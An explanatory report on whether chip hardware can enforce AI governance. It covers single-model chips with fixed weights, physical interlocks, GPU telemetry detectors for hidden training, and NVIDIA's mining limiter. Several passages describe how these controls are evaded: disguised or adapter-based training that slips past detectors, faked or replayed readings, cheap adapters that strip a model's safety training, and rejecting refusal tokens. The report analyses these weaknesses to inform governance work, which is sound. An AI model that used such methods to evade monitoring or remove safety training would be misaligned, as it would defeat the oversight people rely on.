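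Some designers of AI chips leave out general-purpose multipliers to save space. In Li's design the model's weights, the numbers set in training, never change, so each multiplication needs only the shifts and additions for one particular weight. To multiply by 0.375, for example, the circuit adds a quarter of the number to an eighth of it. Li counts 16 gates for this instead of 250. Li tested the idea on an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure, and 64 fixed multipliers took 45 per cent fewer logic blocks than 64 general ones. But even a very small complete network with fixed weights needed 15 times as many logic blocks as a conventional version and did not fit on the chip.

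Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hardwired-Neurons Language Processing Units as General-Purpose Cognitive Substrates*, remove most of the multiplications altogether. They designed circuits for gpt-oss 120B, an open language model from OpenAI whose weights take up four bits each and so have only 16 possible values. A single artificial neuron in this model multiplies 2,880 inputs by 2,880 weights and adds the products. The design first adds up all the inputs that share a weight $a$, using the rule that

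$$ax_1 + ax_2 + \dots + ax_n = a(x_1 + x_2 + \dots + x_n),$$

and then multiplies each total by its weight. This reduces 2,880 multiplications to 16. A ban on general multipliers would barely affect such a chip, even though running a language model is all it does.

Removing an operation therefore usually increases the computing resources a computation needs without making it impossible. It also increases the resources needed for permitted computations that use the same operation.

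### When a cost amounts to prevention

Encryption relies on there being too many possible keys for anyone to try. A 256-bit key has $2^{256}$ possible values, or about $10^{77}$. A computer that tried them all, erasing only one bit per attempt at Landauer's bound and room temperature, would need more than $10^{56}$ joules, which is more than a trillion stars like the Sun give off in their lifetimes. This effectively makes trying every key physically impossible for anyone with an ordinary computer, but it would not stop somebody who found a mathematical shortcut.

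Removing a circuit slows a computation far less than a long key slows a search for that key. Each extra bit in a key doubles the work of trying every key, whereas replacing a multiplier with shifts and additions slows each multiplication by a roughly fixed factor. If the factor is ten, an organisation with ten times as many chips can often make up the difference.

A fixed slowdown can still prevent a computation that has a deadline. The controller of a small drone may have to correct the motors several hundred times a second, and a chip that takes ten times too long cannot keep the drone in the air. A factor of ten would also turn a $100 million training run into a $1 billion one, which most companies could not afford but some governments could. Whether the added time or expense prevents a computation depends on who is trying to run it, how much the result is worth to them, and what alternatives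 they have. Sometimes an alternative is no slower. For example, Hayashi and colleagues' software for four-bit circuits ran faster than the double-precision circuits whose work it replaced.

A cost barrier can also fall when somebody finds a better method. Chipmakers print circuits through patterned plates called photomasks, one for each printing step. Liu and colleagues calculate that putting all of gpt-oss 120B into fixed circuits in the straightforward way would take 176,000 square millimetres of silicon. The manufacturer would have to divide this among more than 200 different chip designs, each with its own masks, at a total cost of at least $6 billion. They call this economically prohibitive.

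Their own design stores the weights in the upper layers of metal wiring instead of in the transistors. The model then fits on 16 chips, which can share 60 of their 70 mask layers, including all the most expensive ones. They estimate that this cuts the cost of the masks by a factor of 112, to about $65 million, and brings the whole initial cost to $184 million. The design exists only as a circuit layout and simulations. But if the estimates are right, rearranging the wires is enough to remove a $6 billion barrier, so nobody could rely on that barrier to keep such chips from being built.

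### Where physical barriers work

Physical prevention is much more reliable when the forbidden thing is physical. A data diode, for example, is a network link that carries data in only one direction. In a common design, one optical fibre connects a light source on the sending side to a light detector on the receiving side. The receiving side has nothing that can shine light back down the fibre, so no software there can send a reply. Power stations use such links to send readings from their control systems to an office network without giving that network, or anyone who breaks into it, a way to reach the controls.

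On most internet connections, the sender waits for the receiver to confirm that data has arrived, but a data diode cannot carry that confirmation back. Engineers therefore add software at each end that works without it, and they often send the data more than once in case some goes missing.

A laboratory could use a data diode to load material onto an isolated computer, and an AI system on that computer could not send anything out through the diode. But the laboratory's staff could not receive the system's answers through it either. If they reversed the diode, it would let the answers out, whether they listed poisons or medicines. The diode controls only the direction of data on one path, and a second cable or a memory stick would get around it.

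A circuit breaker cuts the power when the current stays above a set level. It works well because it responds directly to the cause of the danger, since too much current overheats the wires and starts a fire. Young argues for physical limits on AI by comparing them to circuit breakers. A breaker trips because of the current, whatever the software is meant to do, so no argument can stop it from tripping. On a computer, though, current would be as poor a guide to harm as the number of operations.

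An interlock keeps a machine from operating unless some physical condition holds. The door switch in a microwave oven, for example, prevents heating while the door is open. Interlocks avoid the undecidability problem because they require no prediction.

Accidents with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine, show what can happen when software replaces a hardware interlock. The machine treated patients with either an electron beam or X-rays. To make X-rays, it fired a far stronger electron beam at a metal target, which a turntable moved into position. If the strong beam fired without the target in place, the patient received a massive overdose. The previous model, the Therac-20, had independent circuits and mechanical interlocks to prevent this. The manufacturer, Atomic Energy of Canada Limited, left them out of the Therac-25 and relied on software to check the machine's settings.

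Between 1985 and 1987, the Therac-25 gave six patients massive radiation overdoses, and at least three of them died from their injuries. Nancy Leveson and Clark Turner published a detailed investigation in 1993. At a hospital in Tyler, Texas, an operator entered the wrong beam type and corrected it within eight seconds, but the software missed part of the correction and the machine fired with inconsistent settings. The Therac-20's software contained the same error, but there it only blew fuses, because the hardware stopped the beam. In another accident, the Therac-25's software used a one-byte counter to decide whether to check the turntable's position. The counter returned to zero on every 256th pass, and the software then skipped the check.

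An interlock on the turntable would have prevented these overdoses without any information about the patient or the software. But it would not have prevented a doctor from prescribing the wrong dose, because it lets the machine fire whenever the target and the beam match.

Young's limits on a robot's speed, force and reach would work on the same principle, and engineers already have suitable parts. Gears can limit an arm's speed, a slipping clutch its force, and solid stops its reach. Speed matters most in collisions because a moving object's energy grows with the square of its speed. A five-kilogram moving part of an arm carries 10 joules at two metres per second but about 0.16 joules at a quarter of a metre per second.

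Such limits would prevent some injuries completely, but a slow, weak arm can still put the wrong pill in a cup. A surgical robot also needs enough force to cut, which may be enough to injure. Young's proposal is still a concept. The questions he leaves open include whether a limit on force would reduce the ambiguity about harm that the software has to resolve, and whether restricting the robot's possible actions would make its rules easier to check. He also suggests checking the control circuits of existing robots to find out which safety limits someone could verify physically and which depend entirely on software.

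### Chips that can run only one model

Physical design can also rule out programs if the chip is not a general-purpose computer. The Toronto company Taalas makes chips that each run a single language model, with the model's weights built into the circuits. In *The path to ubiquitous AI*, Bajic, the company's chief executive, introduced the first of them, the HC1, which runs Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model with eight billion weights. The aim is speed and low cost, not safety. He reports that the chip produces 17,000 tokens (short pieces of text, such as words or parts of words) a second for each user. The chipmaker AMD agreed to buy Taalas in August 2026. It completed the purchase in November for about $2.9 billion, according to 박 (2026) in *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략*.

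Taalas has kept the details secret, but The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) gives an outline. The weights are in read-only memory that the manufacturer writes by laying down the chip's wiring, and Bajic told the publication that a single transistor can both store a four-bit weight and multiply by it. A smaller, rewritable memory holds the conversation so far. Taalas changes two layers of metal to make a chip for a different model, and says this takes about two months. The HC1 can hold eight billion weights, and Taalas aims to fit about 20 billion on each chip in its next generation. Larger models would need several chips.

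According to SiliconANGLE's *AMD acquires Taalas to hardwire AI models into silicon* (2026), a finished chip runs only the model that Taalas built it for. It cannot run a rival language model, a weapons simulation or the toxicity predictor. It also cannot train a new model, because training must change the weights. This hardware constraint works like an allowlist with one entry. No update can add another model, because the chip lacks the circuits for it.

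But a chip that can run only one model can still do many tasks. The HC1 cannot run a calculator program, but a user can ask its model what 13 × 11 is, or ask it to write a program and then run that program on an ordinary computer. Liu and colleagues consider this versatility a reason to build such chips, arguing that a single language model can now do so many kinds of work that its hardware no longer has to be general-purpose.

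The user can also change how a fixed model behaves. The HC1 supports low-rank adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that adjust a model for a particular purpose. Where the original model multiplies its input $x$ by a grid of weights $W$, the adapted one computes

$$Wx + BAx,$$

and only the much smaller grids $A$ and $B$ need to be rewritable. For a grid of 4,096 by 4,096 weights, a typical adapter adds less than one per cent to the total. That can be enough to remove safety training. In 2023 Simon Lermen, Charlie Rogers-Smith and Jeffrey Ladish used adapters to make Meta's Llama 2 chat models stop refusing most harmful requests, and spent less than $200. If whoever operates an HC1 can load any adapter they like, fixing the other weights does not prevent this.

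Li's chip would leave even more to software. It would multiply by the fixed weights and return a list of scores. An ordinary processor would keep track of the conversation and use those scores to choose each token. Whoever controlled that processor could reject any token that would begin a refusal.

Designers also have commercial reasons to make their chips more flexible. *BitROM* (2025) presents a design that keeps a language model's weights in read-only memory. It calls fixed weights a major limitation because they restrict the tasks a chip can serve, and it describes earlier designs that added rewritable parts. *Exstill* (2026) proposes fixing only the model's architecture, meaning the sequence of calculations it performs, and loading the weights from outside. Its chip could run any model with that architecture, so it would block many programs but not a harmful model trained to fit it.

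Fixed weights preserve whatever a model learned, including its mistakes, so they would not make its answers ethical even if nobody could add an adapter or interfere with the choice of tokens. If Llama 3.1 8B would help a poisoner choose a molecule, the HC1 will give the same help faster. The chip's version of the model also may not behave exactly like the one Meta tested. Taalas compressed the weights to three and six bits, which Bajic acknowledges made the answers somewhat worse, so a safety test of the original model would need repeating on the chip.

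To correct a dangerous flaw in a model with fixed weights, the manufacturer has to make new chips and the owners have to install them. Liu and colleagues estimate that each new set of weights for their 16-chip design would cost $44.3 million.

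## Recognising a prohibited workload from inside the chip

To block only prohibited work, a general-purpose accelerator would have to recognise it from something its circuits can measure. Accelerators already measure much of their own operation, because engineers use the readings to find faults and improve performance.

### What a chip can measure

NVIDIA's H100, a data-centre GPU, has counters for arithmetic operations, instructions, memory accesses, power consumption and the traffic on its links to other chips and to the host computer, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) describes how a cloud company could use such readings to estimate how much computation a customer has done. Counting operations is the most direct method. Memory traffic also allows an estimate, because every calculation needs numbers to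 work on. Power is a rougher guide because, although a busy chip draws far more than an idle one, twice the power does not mean twice the work. Traffic between chips indicates which chips are working on the same job, though not what the job is. A limit on the total computation in a training run would require knowing which chips are involved.

Some readings also indicate the type of job. A high share of multiplications and additions among a chip's instructions suggests AI work. Training differs physically from inference, which means running a finished model and only passes data forward through it. A training step adds a backward pass, which works out how to adjust each weight and takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass. An optimiser update then changes the weights. Memory speed limits this update, so the arithmetic circuits are less busy and the chip's power draw briefly dips.

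No counter records who asked for a computation, why they wanted it, or what will happen to the output. A digital signature can prove that a request came from the holder of a particular key, but the holder may lie about the purpose.

The chip holds the data it processes, so a designer could add circuits to inspect it. Heim and colleagues treat this as a separate, more intrusive check, and say that cloud companies cannot simply have access to customers' code and data. They suggest that a protected area of the processor could let a customer prove one fact about a job, such as that it did not use a certain dataset, without revealing anything else. In 2024 nobody had fully validated such methods in commercial use.

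### What the 95 per cent figure measured

Policy papers often cite a result from the MIT Supercloud, a computing cluster at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, to support workload monitoring. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* says that classifiers trained on the cluster's data identified AI training with 95 per cent accuracy across ten model architectures. The 95 per cent figure is real, but it measures the classifiers' accuracy on a different task.

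In *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2022) published data from 3,430 jobs they ran using ten families of neural network, including networks for images, text and molecules. They recorded seven GPU readings, such as power, temperature and memory use. The task was to identify which of 26 versions of these networks was running from about a minute of readings. Their best method got 93 per cent right with a minute from the middle of each job, but only 82 per cent with the first minute. They suggest that jobs look alike at the start because they are all loading and preparing data.

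The 95 per cent figure comes from Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022), in *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*. They divided each complete recording into 100 or 1,000 sections and gave the classifier the average or the spread of the readings in each. All the labelled jobs were deep learning, so the study did not test whether the classifier could distinguish AI training from a weather simulation or a video game. The figure may also be somewhat high. Jobs that used several GPUs produced several recordings, 19,481 in all, and the researchers do not mention keeping recordings of the same job together when they divided the data between training and testing. The training data may therefore have included near-copies of the test cases. Nobody in the study tried to disguise a job.

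### Detecting training that somebody has disguised

Distinguishing training from everything else when the user may be hiding it matters more for regulation. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) tested this in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of NVIDIA GPU, from a laptop chip to the B200, taking nine built-in readings once a second. The runs included training, inference, scientific computing, cryptocurrency mining and graphics. Their classifier, a random forest, combines the votes of 400 decision trees, each of which sorts cases through a series of simple tests. It was 98.2 per cent accurate at detecting whether a GPU was training a model.

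Over five rounds, the researchers also devised 20 families of disguise to evade the classifier, such as slowing the chip's clock, imitating mining, or mixing a little training into a lot of inference. After each round they retrained the classifier on the new examples. Once the classifier had trained on examples of a disguise, it detected every use of it. In a harder test, the researchers left one family out of the training and measured how much of it the classifier detected. The average was 95.2 per cent, or 92.2 per cent including attacks designed with access to an earlier classifier's inner workings. Detection of those informed attacks ranged from 43 to 87 per cent. Training spread over several GPUs was easier to recognise, at 99.6 per cent or more, because the chips have to exchange their results.

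Training on a given amount of text takes about three times as much energy as just processing it, so Rahman and Tajdari expect detectors to keep an advantage. But their nine readings do not include how much text the model has processed. A chip that has used three units of energy may have trained on one batch of text or answered questions about three batches. The extra energy makes hidden training slower or more expensive but may not reveal it.

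Their results also assume that the readings are genuine. The operator's software normally collects them, so the operator could invent readings or replay old ones from a permitted job. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this problem by clamping a current probe around the power cable of an NVIDIA H200. From five seconds of current, their classifier separated training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy on language models that were not in its training data. The probe took 10 million readings a second, but keeping only one in 256 made little difference. A sensor inside the chip could therefore be much slower than the probe, though it would still need to be far faster than the built-in readings, which update tens of times a second.

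Gargiulo and Kulp then tried four disguises, which slowed training by between 28 and 69 per cent. They tested the classifier on each disguise after training it on examples of the other three. It detected at least 99 per cent of training under three of the disguises, but only 48 to 88 per cent, depending on the model, under the fourth, which mixed inference with training that changed only a low-rank adapter. Adding a test for the dip in power that accompanies the optimiser update raised this to at least 98 per cent. Detecting adapter training matters because it takes little compute and can remove a model's safety training.

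Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, took the opposite approach, similar to an allowlist. The operator declares what a GPU will do, the inspector records its supply current during that workload, and the detector then flags anything that looks different. The detector needs no examples of training or of ways to disguise it. On one H200 running a small model, it flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second samples that contained hidden training. It also detected all 188 episodes of training slipped into declared inference, typically within three seconds.

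The detector depends heavily on the quality of the original recordings. If the inspector forgets to record a permitted activity, the mistake is obvious, because the alarm sounds almost continuously whenever that activity runs. But if the operator secretly trains a model during the recording, the detector can miss later training without any sign of a fault. In one test, Kimpson added 18 samples of training to the 340 that set the alarm threshold, and detection of the best-hidden run fell to zero. Undisguised training still set off the alarm, so an inspector who tested the detector with it would have found nothing wrong.

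An alarm from this detector means that the work was undeclared, not that it was prohibited. Test programs that ran no AI model, such as one that only multiplied large matrices, kept the alarm on 99.8 per cent of the time. The detector also flagged a program that performed every step of training but discarded all changes to the weights, so an alarm does not prove that anyone trained a model. The declared work in the experiment was one model processing prompts, generating answers or sitting idle. A cloud company with thousands of customers would have to record far more, and Kimpson did not test how well the method works with a longer list.

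### Training and wrongdoing

These detectors work because training and inference are different procedures. Telling right uses of a computer from wrong ones is far harder because both can involve the same procedure, as with the drug company and the poisoner who run the same toxicity program.

*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (Reuel, Bucknall et al., 2024) lists as unsolved whether cloud companies' data could reveal that an inference job involves malicious cyber activity. This is narrower than asking whether a job is unethical, and hacking might at least leave some indirect traces, such as unusual patterns of use. The question remains open despite the detectors of 2026.

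Someone building a detector for unethical work would also need labelled examples. Rahman and Tajdari could label every run as training or not because they had started it themselves. To label real jobs as right or wrong, somebody would have to investigate each user's purpose and settle any disagreement about whether it was acceptable. The detector would learn those judgements, along with any accidental pattern in the examples. If most of the known poisoners had used old graphics cards, for instance, it might flag old graphics cards.

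### Rare offences and false alarms

Suppose, however, that someone did build a detector for prohibited jobs. Assume, purely for illustration, that it is 95 per cent accurate on both prohibited and permitted jobs, and that one job in 1,000 is prohibited. Out of 100,000 jobs, it would give these results:

| | Jobs | Stopped | Allowed to run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 100 | 95 | 5 |
| Permitted | 99,900 | 4,995 | 94,905 |

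The chip would stop 5,090 jobs, and 4,995 of those stops, about 98 per cent, would be mistaken. In general, if a fraction $p$ of jobs is prohibited, and the detector stops a fraction $d$ of the prohibited jobs and a fraction $f$ of the permitted ones, the mistaken share of its stops is

$$\frac{f(1-p)}{f(1-p) + dp}.$$

When $p$ is tiny, the result depends mostly on $f$. For at least half of the stops to be correct in this example, the detector must stop no more than about one in 1,050 permitted jobs.

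The share of a classifier's alarms that are correct depends on how common training is among the jobs it checks. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier recognised 98.9 per cent of training and wrongly flagged 3.06 per cent of other work. More than 60 per cent of the runs in their collection were training, so about 97 per cent of its alarms were correct. If only one job in 1,000 involved training, and the error rates stayed the same, about 3 per cent would be correct.

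A second check would reduce the number of mistaken stops. If an independent detector of the same quality examined the 5,090 stopped jobs, it would again flag about 90 prohibited jobs and 250 permitted ones, so nearly three quarters of the final stops would still be mistaken. A second detector that used the same readings as the first would probably make many of the same errors and so help even less. Watching a job for longer also provides more evidence, but this works better for a training run that lasts for weeks than for a toxicity calculation that finishes in minutes.

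To reduce false alarms, Kimpson's detector raises an alarm only when three of five successive samples look wrong. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work. At that rate, a data centre with 10,000 GPUs would have more than 1,100 false alarms an hour. The rate on busy chips is uncertain, because the GPU was idle for all but about half an hour of the test.

How much false alarms matter depends on how they are handled. Kimpson compares an alarm to an anomaly under nuclear safeguards, where inspectors investigate before anyone concludes that a state has broken the rules. When a chip refuses work automatically, no inspector checks the alarm first, so every false alarm stops a legitimate job. The chip's designer could make the detector less sensitive, but more prohibited jobs would get through.

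### NVIDIA's limit on Ethereum mining

NVIDIA's 2021 mining limiter, which first appeared on the RTX 3060, is the best-known attempt to make a mass-market chip perform badly at one class of computation. Ethereum miners earned money by guessing answers to mathematical puzzles. Each guess meant running data through a fixed formula called a hash function, and a card's hash rate is the number of guesses it makes per second.

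*GeForce Is Made for Gaming, CMP Is Made to Mine* (Wuebbling, 2021) announced that the driver for NVIDIA's RTX 3060 would detect "specific attributes" of the Ethereum algorithm and then limit the card's hash rate. NVIDIA launched a separate line of cards for professional miners at the same time. *Cryptominers have already cracked Nvidia's RTX 3060 hash rate limiter* reports that the limiter cut the rate from 40–45 million hashes a second to 20–25 million. It also quotes NVIDIA's assurance that "End users cannot remove the hash limiter from the driver", because the driver, chip and firmware checked one another.

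This was an unusually easy workload to recognise. The Ethereum network accepted only the results of one published algorithm, so miners could not switch to a different calculation to avoid detection. A developer training an AI model can change the model, the size of each step or the order of the work and still get a useful result. NVIDIA also did not have to judge anyone's purpose, because it wanted to slow all Ethereum mining on these cards.

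The card went on sale on 25 February, and less than three weeks later NVIDIA's own faulty driver removed most of the limit. Smith estimated at the time that an unrestricted RTX 3060 could earn a miner about $5 a day. NVIDIA restored the limit in a later driver that year, as Laptop Mag's *Nvidia limits Ethereum mining for RTX 3060 again* reported. In May 2021 the company extended it to newly made RTX 3080, 3070 and 3060 Ti cards. Wuebbling, in *A Further Step to Getting GeForce Cards into the Hands of Gamers*, said that these would carry a "Lite Hash Rate" label to inform buyers. Cards people already owned kept their full speed. By early 2022, nearly all the desktop gaming cards NVIDIA shipped from that generation had the limit, according to NVIDIA's *CFO Commentary on Fourth Quarter and Fiscal 2022 Results*.

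Mining software weakened the limit in stages. TechRadar's *Nvidia's anti-cryptomining GPUs have finally been 100% unlocked* reports that some programs recovered 70 to 80 per cent of a card's normal speed within weeks. Some miners used the card's full capacity by mining a second cryptocurrency at the same time. In May 2022 the company NiceHash announced software that restored full speed. PC Gamer's *Nvidia's GPU mining limiter has been fully unlocked* cites an outside test on an RTX 3080 Ti, which reached 117 million hashes a second, up from 85–88 million. Results on other cards were mixed, and a couple of RTX 3060 owners reported no improvement.

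The limit lost its purpose on 15 September 2022, when Ethereum switched to a system that does not use mining. The following month, NVIDIA released drivers that no longer applied the limiter, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Allegedly Restores Mining Performance On GeForce RTX 30 LHR GPUs*. The measure had lasted about twenty months, and full-speed mining software had been available for the last five.

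PC Gamer's *Nvidia kills mostly meaningless crypto-mining limiter on RTX 30-series GPUs* (2022) tested the new drivers that removed the limiter, and an RTX 3080 Ti mining Ethereum Classic went from 75 million to more than 103 million hashes a second. The limiter had responded to the form of the calculation, so it slowed Ethereum Classic, a separate currency with an algorithm nearly identical to Ethereum's, but let some other currencies run at full speed.

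## Gates with a "pause" and a "refuse" state: the ternary logic proposal

A detector's output has no effect until a circuit acts on it. NVIDIA's mining limiter slowed the card, but a designer might want a circuit that blocks an action completely or holds it while someone considers it. Lev Goukassian's Ternary Moral Logic is the most explicit proposal for building such responses into logic gates. Ternary logic uses three signal values instead of two, and Goukassian gives each an ethical meaning. Goukassian self-published the hardware design on web pages, separately from two articles in the journal *AI and Ethics* (2025 and 2026).

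### Three voltages and two lanes

The main page on the circuits, *Hardware-Enforceable Ethical Governance*, matches each value to a voltage on a single wire, with a supply of 1.1 volts:

| Value | Voltage | Meaning | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | 1.1 V (full supply) | Proceed | Carry out the action and log it |
| 0 | 0.55 V (half supply) | Pause | Suspend the action until its ethical status is clear |
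| −1 | 0 V (ground) | Refuse | Block the action and record why |

The design has two lanes that run in parallel. In the first, the AI system perceives, reasons, plans and prepares its response. In the second, dedicated hardware evaluates what the system proposes to do. An interlock at the output releases nothing until the second lane approves and writes a log entry with the decision, its context and the time. Goukassian calls this rule "No Log = No Action", and *The End of Invisible Decisions* specifies that the system creates the log before it takes any action.

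Suppose an AI agent is trying to order chemicals. The first lane drafts the order and puts it in an output buffer. The second lane examines the draft and sets a verdict. If the verdict is "proceed", the interlock sends the order once the log entry exists. If it is "pause", the order stays in the buffer. If it is "refuse", the system records a refusal and does not send the order.

The log rule is the most practical part of the design because a circuit can test whether a memory has confirmed that it stored an entry. That confirmation is a physical fact, like whether a microwave oven's door is shut, but the circuit cannot test whether the entry is true. Goukassian also wants to publish fingerprints of the logs on a blockchain, a ledger that many parties hold copies of. This would reveal whether anyone altered an entry later, but not whether it was false from the start.

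*Hardware Enforceability in Advanced AI* puts the second lane on a separate coprocessor, because replacing whole arrays of GPUs with ternary chips would be inefficient. The GPU would run the model as usual and send the model's proposed actions to the coprocessor over a modified version of NVLink, NVIDIA's connection between chips. The coprocessor would then control whether those actions reached the network or a machine's motors. NVIDIA's Sentry also runs on a separate processor in the path of an AI agent.

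This arrangement doesn't make any computation impossible. If someone asked for toxicity scores, the GPU would finish calculating them before the coprocessor decided whether to release them. The block would work only if the GPU had no other connection to the outside world.

The permanent circuits would contain few of the ethical rules. Goukassian would fix the three states, the two-lane structure and the log rule in transistors, but the policies that determine what counts as harmful would be software, which the operator could change.

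### What NULL means in the original circuits

Goukassian borrows circuits developed for chips without a clock. In most chips, a clock signal sets when every part moves to its next step, and the designer makes sure each calculation finishes in time. A clockless, or asynchronous, chip needs another way to detect when a result is ready. *NULL Convention Logic* (Fant and Brandt, 1996) puts this information into the signals themselves.

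NULL Convention Logic (NCL) usually represents each bit with two wires. Zhang, Ponugoti and colleagues (2026), in *Monolithic 3D Integration for Null Convention Logic (NCL)-Based Asynchronous Circuits*, give the code:

| First wire | Second wire | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | NULL, no data available |
| 0 | 1 | DATA0, an ordinary 0 |
| 1 | 0 | DATA1, an ordinary 1 |
| 1 | 1 | Invalid |

Semiconductor Engineering's *the power of logic* describes NULL as "essentially a non-data value". It works as a spacer, like the gap between two printed words. An NCL circuit that adds 60 and 25 goes through these steps:

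1. All its wires start at NULL.
2. The inputs change to 60 and 25, and the outputs change from NULL to data one by one.
3. When every output bit holds data, a completion detector signals that the answer, 85, is ready.
4. The inputs return to NULL, and the outputs follow.
5. When every output is NULL again, the circuit can accept the next pair of numbers.

Without the spacer, the next part of the chip could not distinguish two answers of 85 in a row from one that lasted a long time.

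Delay-insensitive ternary logic (DITL) does the same job with one wire per bit. *Delay Insensitive Ternary CMOS Logic for Secure Hardware* (Nair, Smith and Di, 2015) uses ground for 0, half voltage for NULL and full voltage for 1. *A useful application of CMOS ternary logic* (Mariani, Roncella and colleagues, 1997) describes an earlier asynchronous circuit that also used a third voltage as its idle state.

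Goukassian keeps DITL's voltages but gives them new meanings that do not fit how the circuits normally work. In DITL, ground means 0. The number 85 is 01010101 in binary, so four of the eight wires carrying it would be at ground, which would mean four refusals in Goukassian's scheme. Every wire also returns to half voltage between numbers, which would mean a pause. A DITL circuit that Nair and colleagues tested took 5.43 nanoseconds for a full cycle of data and NULL. If it ran continuously, it would pause about 184 million times a second, even when no ethical problem had arisen.

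A designer could avoid this confusion by reserving one wire for verdicts. Later circuits would wait while that wire was at NULL, as they do for any late data, so they would actually halt. The pause would also use little power, as *The Architecture of Ethical AGI* points out, because almost nothing switches during it. But the wire would be at NULL before every verdict, so its state would not show whether the evaluation was inconclusive, still running or broken. Waiting is often safe in all three cases, but a person asked to resolve the pause would need another signal to explain it.

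Goukassian's pages also give conflicting descriptions of a refusal. On the main page, it is a valid data value, which the next circuit would accept like any other 0 unless the designer added something to treat it as a block. In *Hardware Enforceability in Advanced AI*, the coprocessor instead destroys the token, the signal that allows an action to proceed. In NCL, a missing token leaves the wire at NULL, so the circuit waiting for it would treat the refusal as a pause.

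A chip can represent hesitation without ternary logic, because two ordinary wires have four possible combinations. NCL uses one of these for NULL. *The Architecture of Ethical AGI* argues that a binary system without a physical state for hesitation must round an uncertain case to the nearest executable action, but a spare combination can serve as that state. Goukassian objects that imitating ternary logic on binary hardware adds delay, memory use and security weaknesses. Those drawbacks might matter if the whole chip used ternary arithmetic, but one verdict per action needs only one extra wire.

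The single ternary wire does have a modest advantage. *Ternary Moral Logic Integration with Advanced AI Systems* warns that attackers could use NCL's invalid state, in which both wires are at 1, to trigger hidden malicious circuitry, because engineers usually test only the valid states. A wire with three voltages has no fourth state to exploit this way.

### One gate and three harm indicators

Goukassian wants to translate ethical policies into threshold gates, the basic parts of NCL. As Zhang and colleagues explain, an m-of-n gate has n inputs, and its output becomes 1 when at least m of them are 1. The output then stays at 1 until every input has returned to 0, a form of memory called hysteresis. NCL has 27 kinds of gate, including some that give certain inputs more weight.

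A two-of-three gate could decide whether to block the agent's chemical order. Suppose input A is 1 if a text classifier flags the request, B is 1 if the supplier has not approved the buyer, and C is 1 if the order includes a controlled substance. An output of 1 blocks the order.

| Step | A | B | C | Output | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No indicator is on |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | One indicator is too few |
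| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | Two indicators reach the threshold |
| 4 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | The gate holds its output while any input is on |
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | Every input has cleared |

If $Z$ is the present output, the next one is

$$Z_{\text{next}} = AB + AC + BC + Z(A + B + C),$$

where multiplication means AND and a plus sign means OR. The first three terms switch the output on, and the last one holds it there. This is why the outputs at steps 2 and 4 differ, although each step has exactly one indicator on.

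Goukassian values hysteresis because it would stop a verdict from flickering when electrical noise disturbs the signals. But it would not keep the order blocked until somebody reviews it. At step 5 the block disappears as soon as the indicators clear, whatever the reason. A lasting hold would need another circuit with a separate release signal.

The gate enforces its rule reliably, but people and software make all the ethical judgements before the signals reach it. People trained the classifier, approved the buyers and listed the controlled substances. The designer also chose the threshold. A one-of-three gate would have blocked the order at step 2, while a three-of-three gate would never have blocked it.

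A poisoner who triggered only one indicator would get the order through. An input of 0 is also ambiguous, because it should mean that an indicator detected no harm but may come from a broken classifier. The two-wire code solves this by giving "no harm" its own signal, so the circuit can require a signal from every indicator. Goukassian proposes a ternary voting circuit on this principle, in which any NULL input makes the output NULL. However, one failed indicator would then hold up every order.

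Goukassian's own diagrams also put the judgement before the gate. In the *Ternary Moral Logic* flowchart, an "Ethical Uncertainty Score" determines whether the system pauses, refuses or proceeds. To calculate that score, a designer would still have to specify harm precisely enough to test for it, and the threshold gate does not help with that.

### Checking the performance figures

To show that ternary enforcement would not need a prohibitive amount of power or time, *Hardware-Enforceable Ethical Governance* gives figures for a four-bit adder, which adds numbers from 0 to 15. The DITL version uses 128.3 microwatts, takes 258.9 nanoseconds and consumes 33.2 femtojoules per operation, compared with 285.1 microwatts, 340.7 nanoseconds and 97.2 femtojoules for the NCL version. These figures could indicate how much power and time the basic circuits need, but an adder does not evaluate or refuse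 anything.

The figures also conflict with one another. Energy is power multiplied by time, so the DITL adder should use

$$128.3 \times 10^{-6}\ \text{W} \times 258.9 \times 10^{-9}\ \text{s} = 33.2 \times 10^{-12}\ \text{J}.$$

That is 33.2 picojoules, a thousand times the stated energy. The NCL figures are wrong by the same factor, so the claimed savings of 55 per cent in power, 24 per cent in delay and 66 per cent in energy still follow from the two rows. Either the energies should be in picojoules or the delays in picoseconds.

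Neither correction fits easily with Nair and colleagues' 2015 results. Their DITL full adder, which adds single bits, used between 284 and 311 femtojoules per operation and produced its outputs in less than 0.7 nanoseconds. A simple four-bit adder contains four such units, so it should need about 1,200 femtojoules. The stated 33.2 femtojoules is about a ninth of what one unit used, and 33.2 picojoules is nearly 28 times the estimate for four. Different transistors or test conditions might explain part of the gap.

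The exact origin of Goukassian's figures is unclear. The page compares DITL with a design called "NCL-10G", a label that also appears in the 2015 paper's tests of full adders, so the figures may come from the same line of research. But the 2015 paper's main comparison does not support the claim that DITL is faster. It includes another clockless design, the pre-charge half-buffer (PCHB):

| Design | Full cycle | Energy per operation | Transistors |
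|---|---|---|---|
| DITL, first version | 5.43 ns | 50.3 fJ | 78 |
| PCHB | 4.49 ns | 86.3 fJ | 46 |
| NCL | 3.61 ns | 70.8 fJ | 151 |

DITL used 29 per cent less energy than NCL and about half as many transistors, but its cycle took 50 per cent longer. An earlier conference paper, *Delay-Insensitive Ternary Logic* (2009), also claimed advantages over NCL in energy and area.

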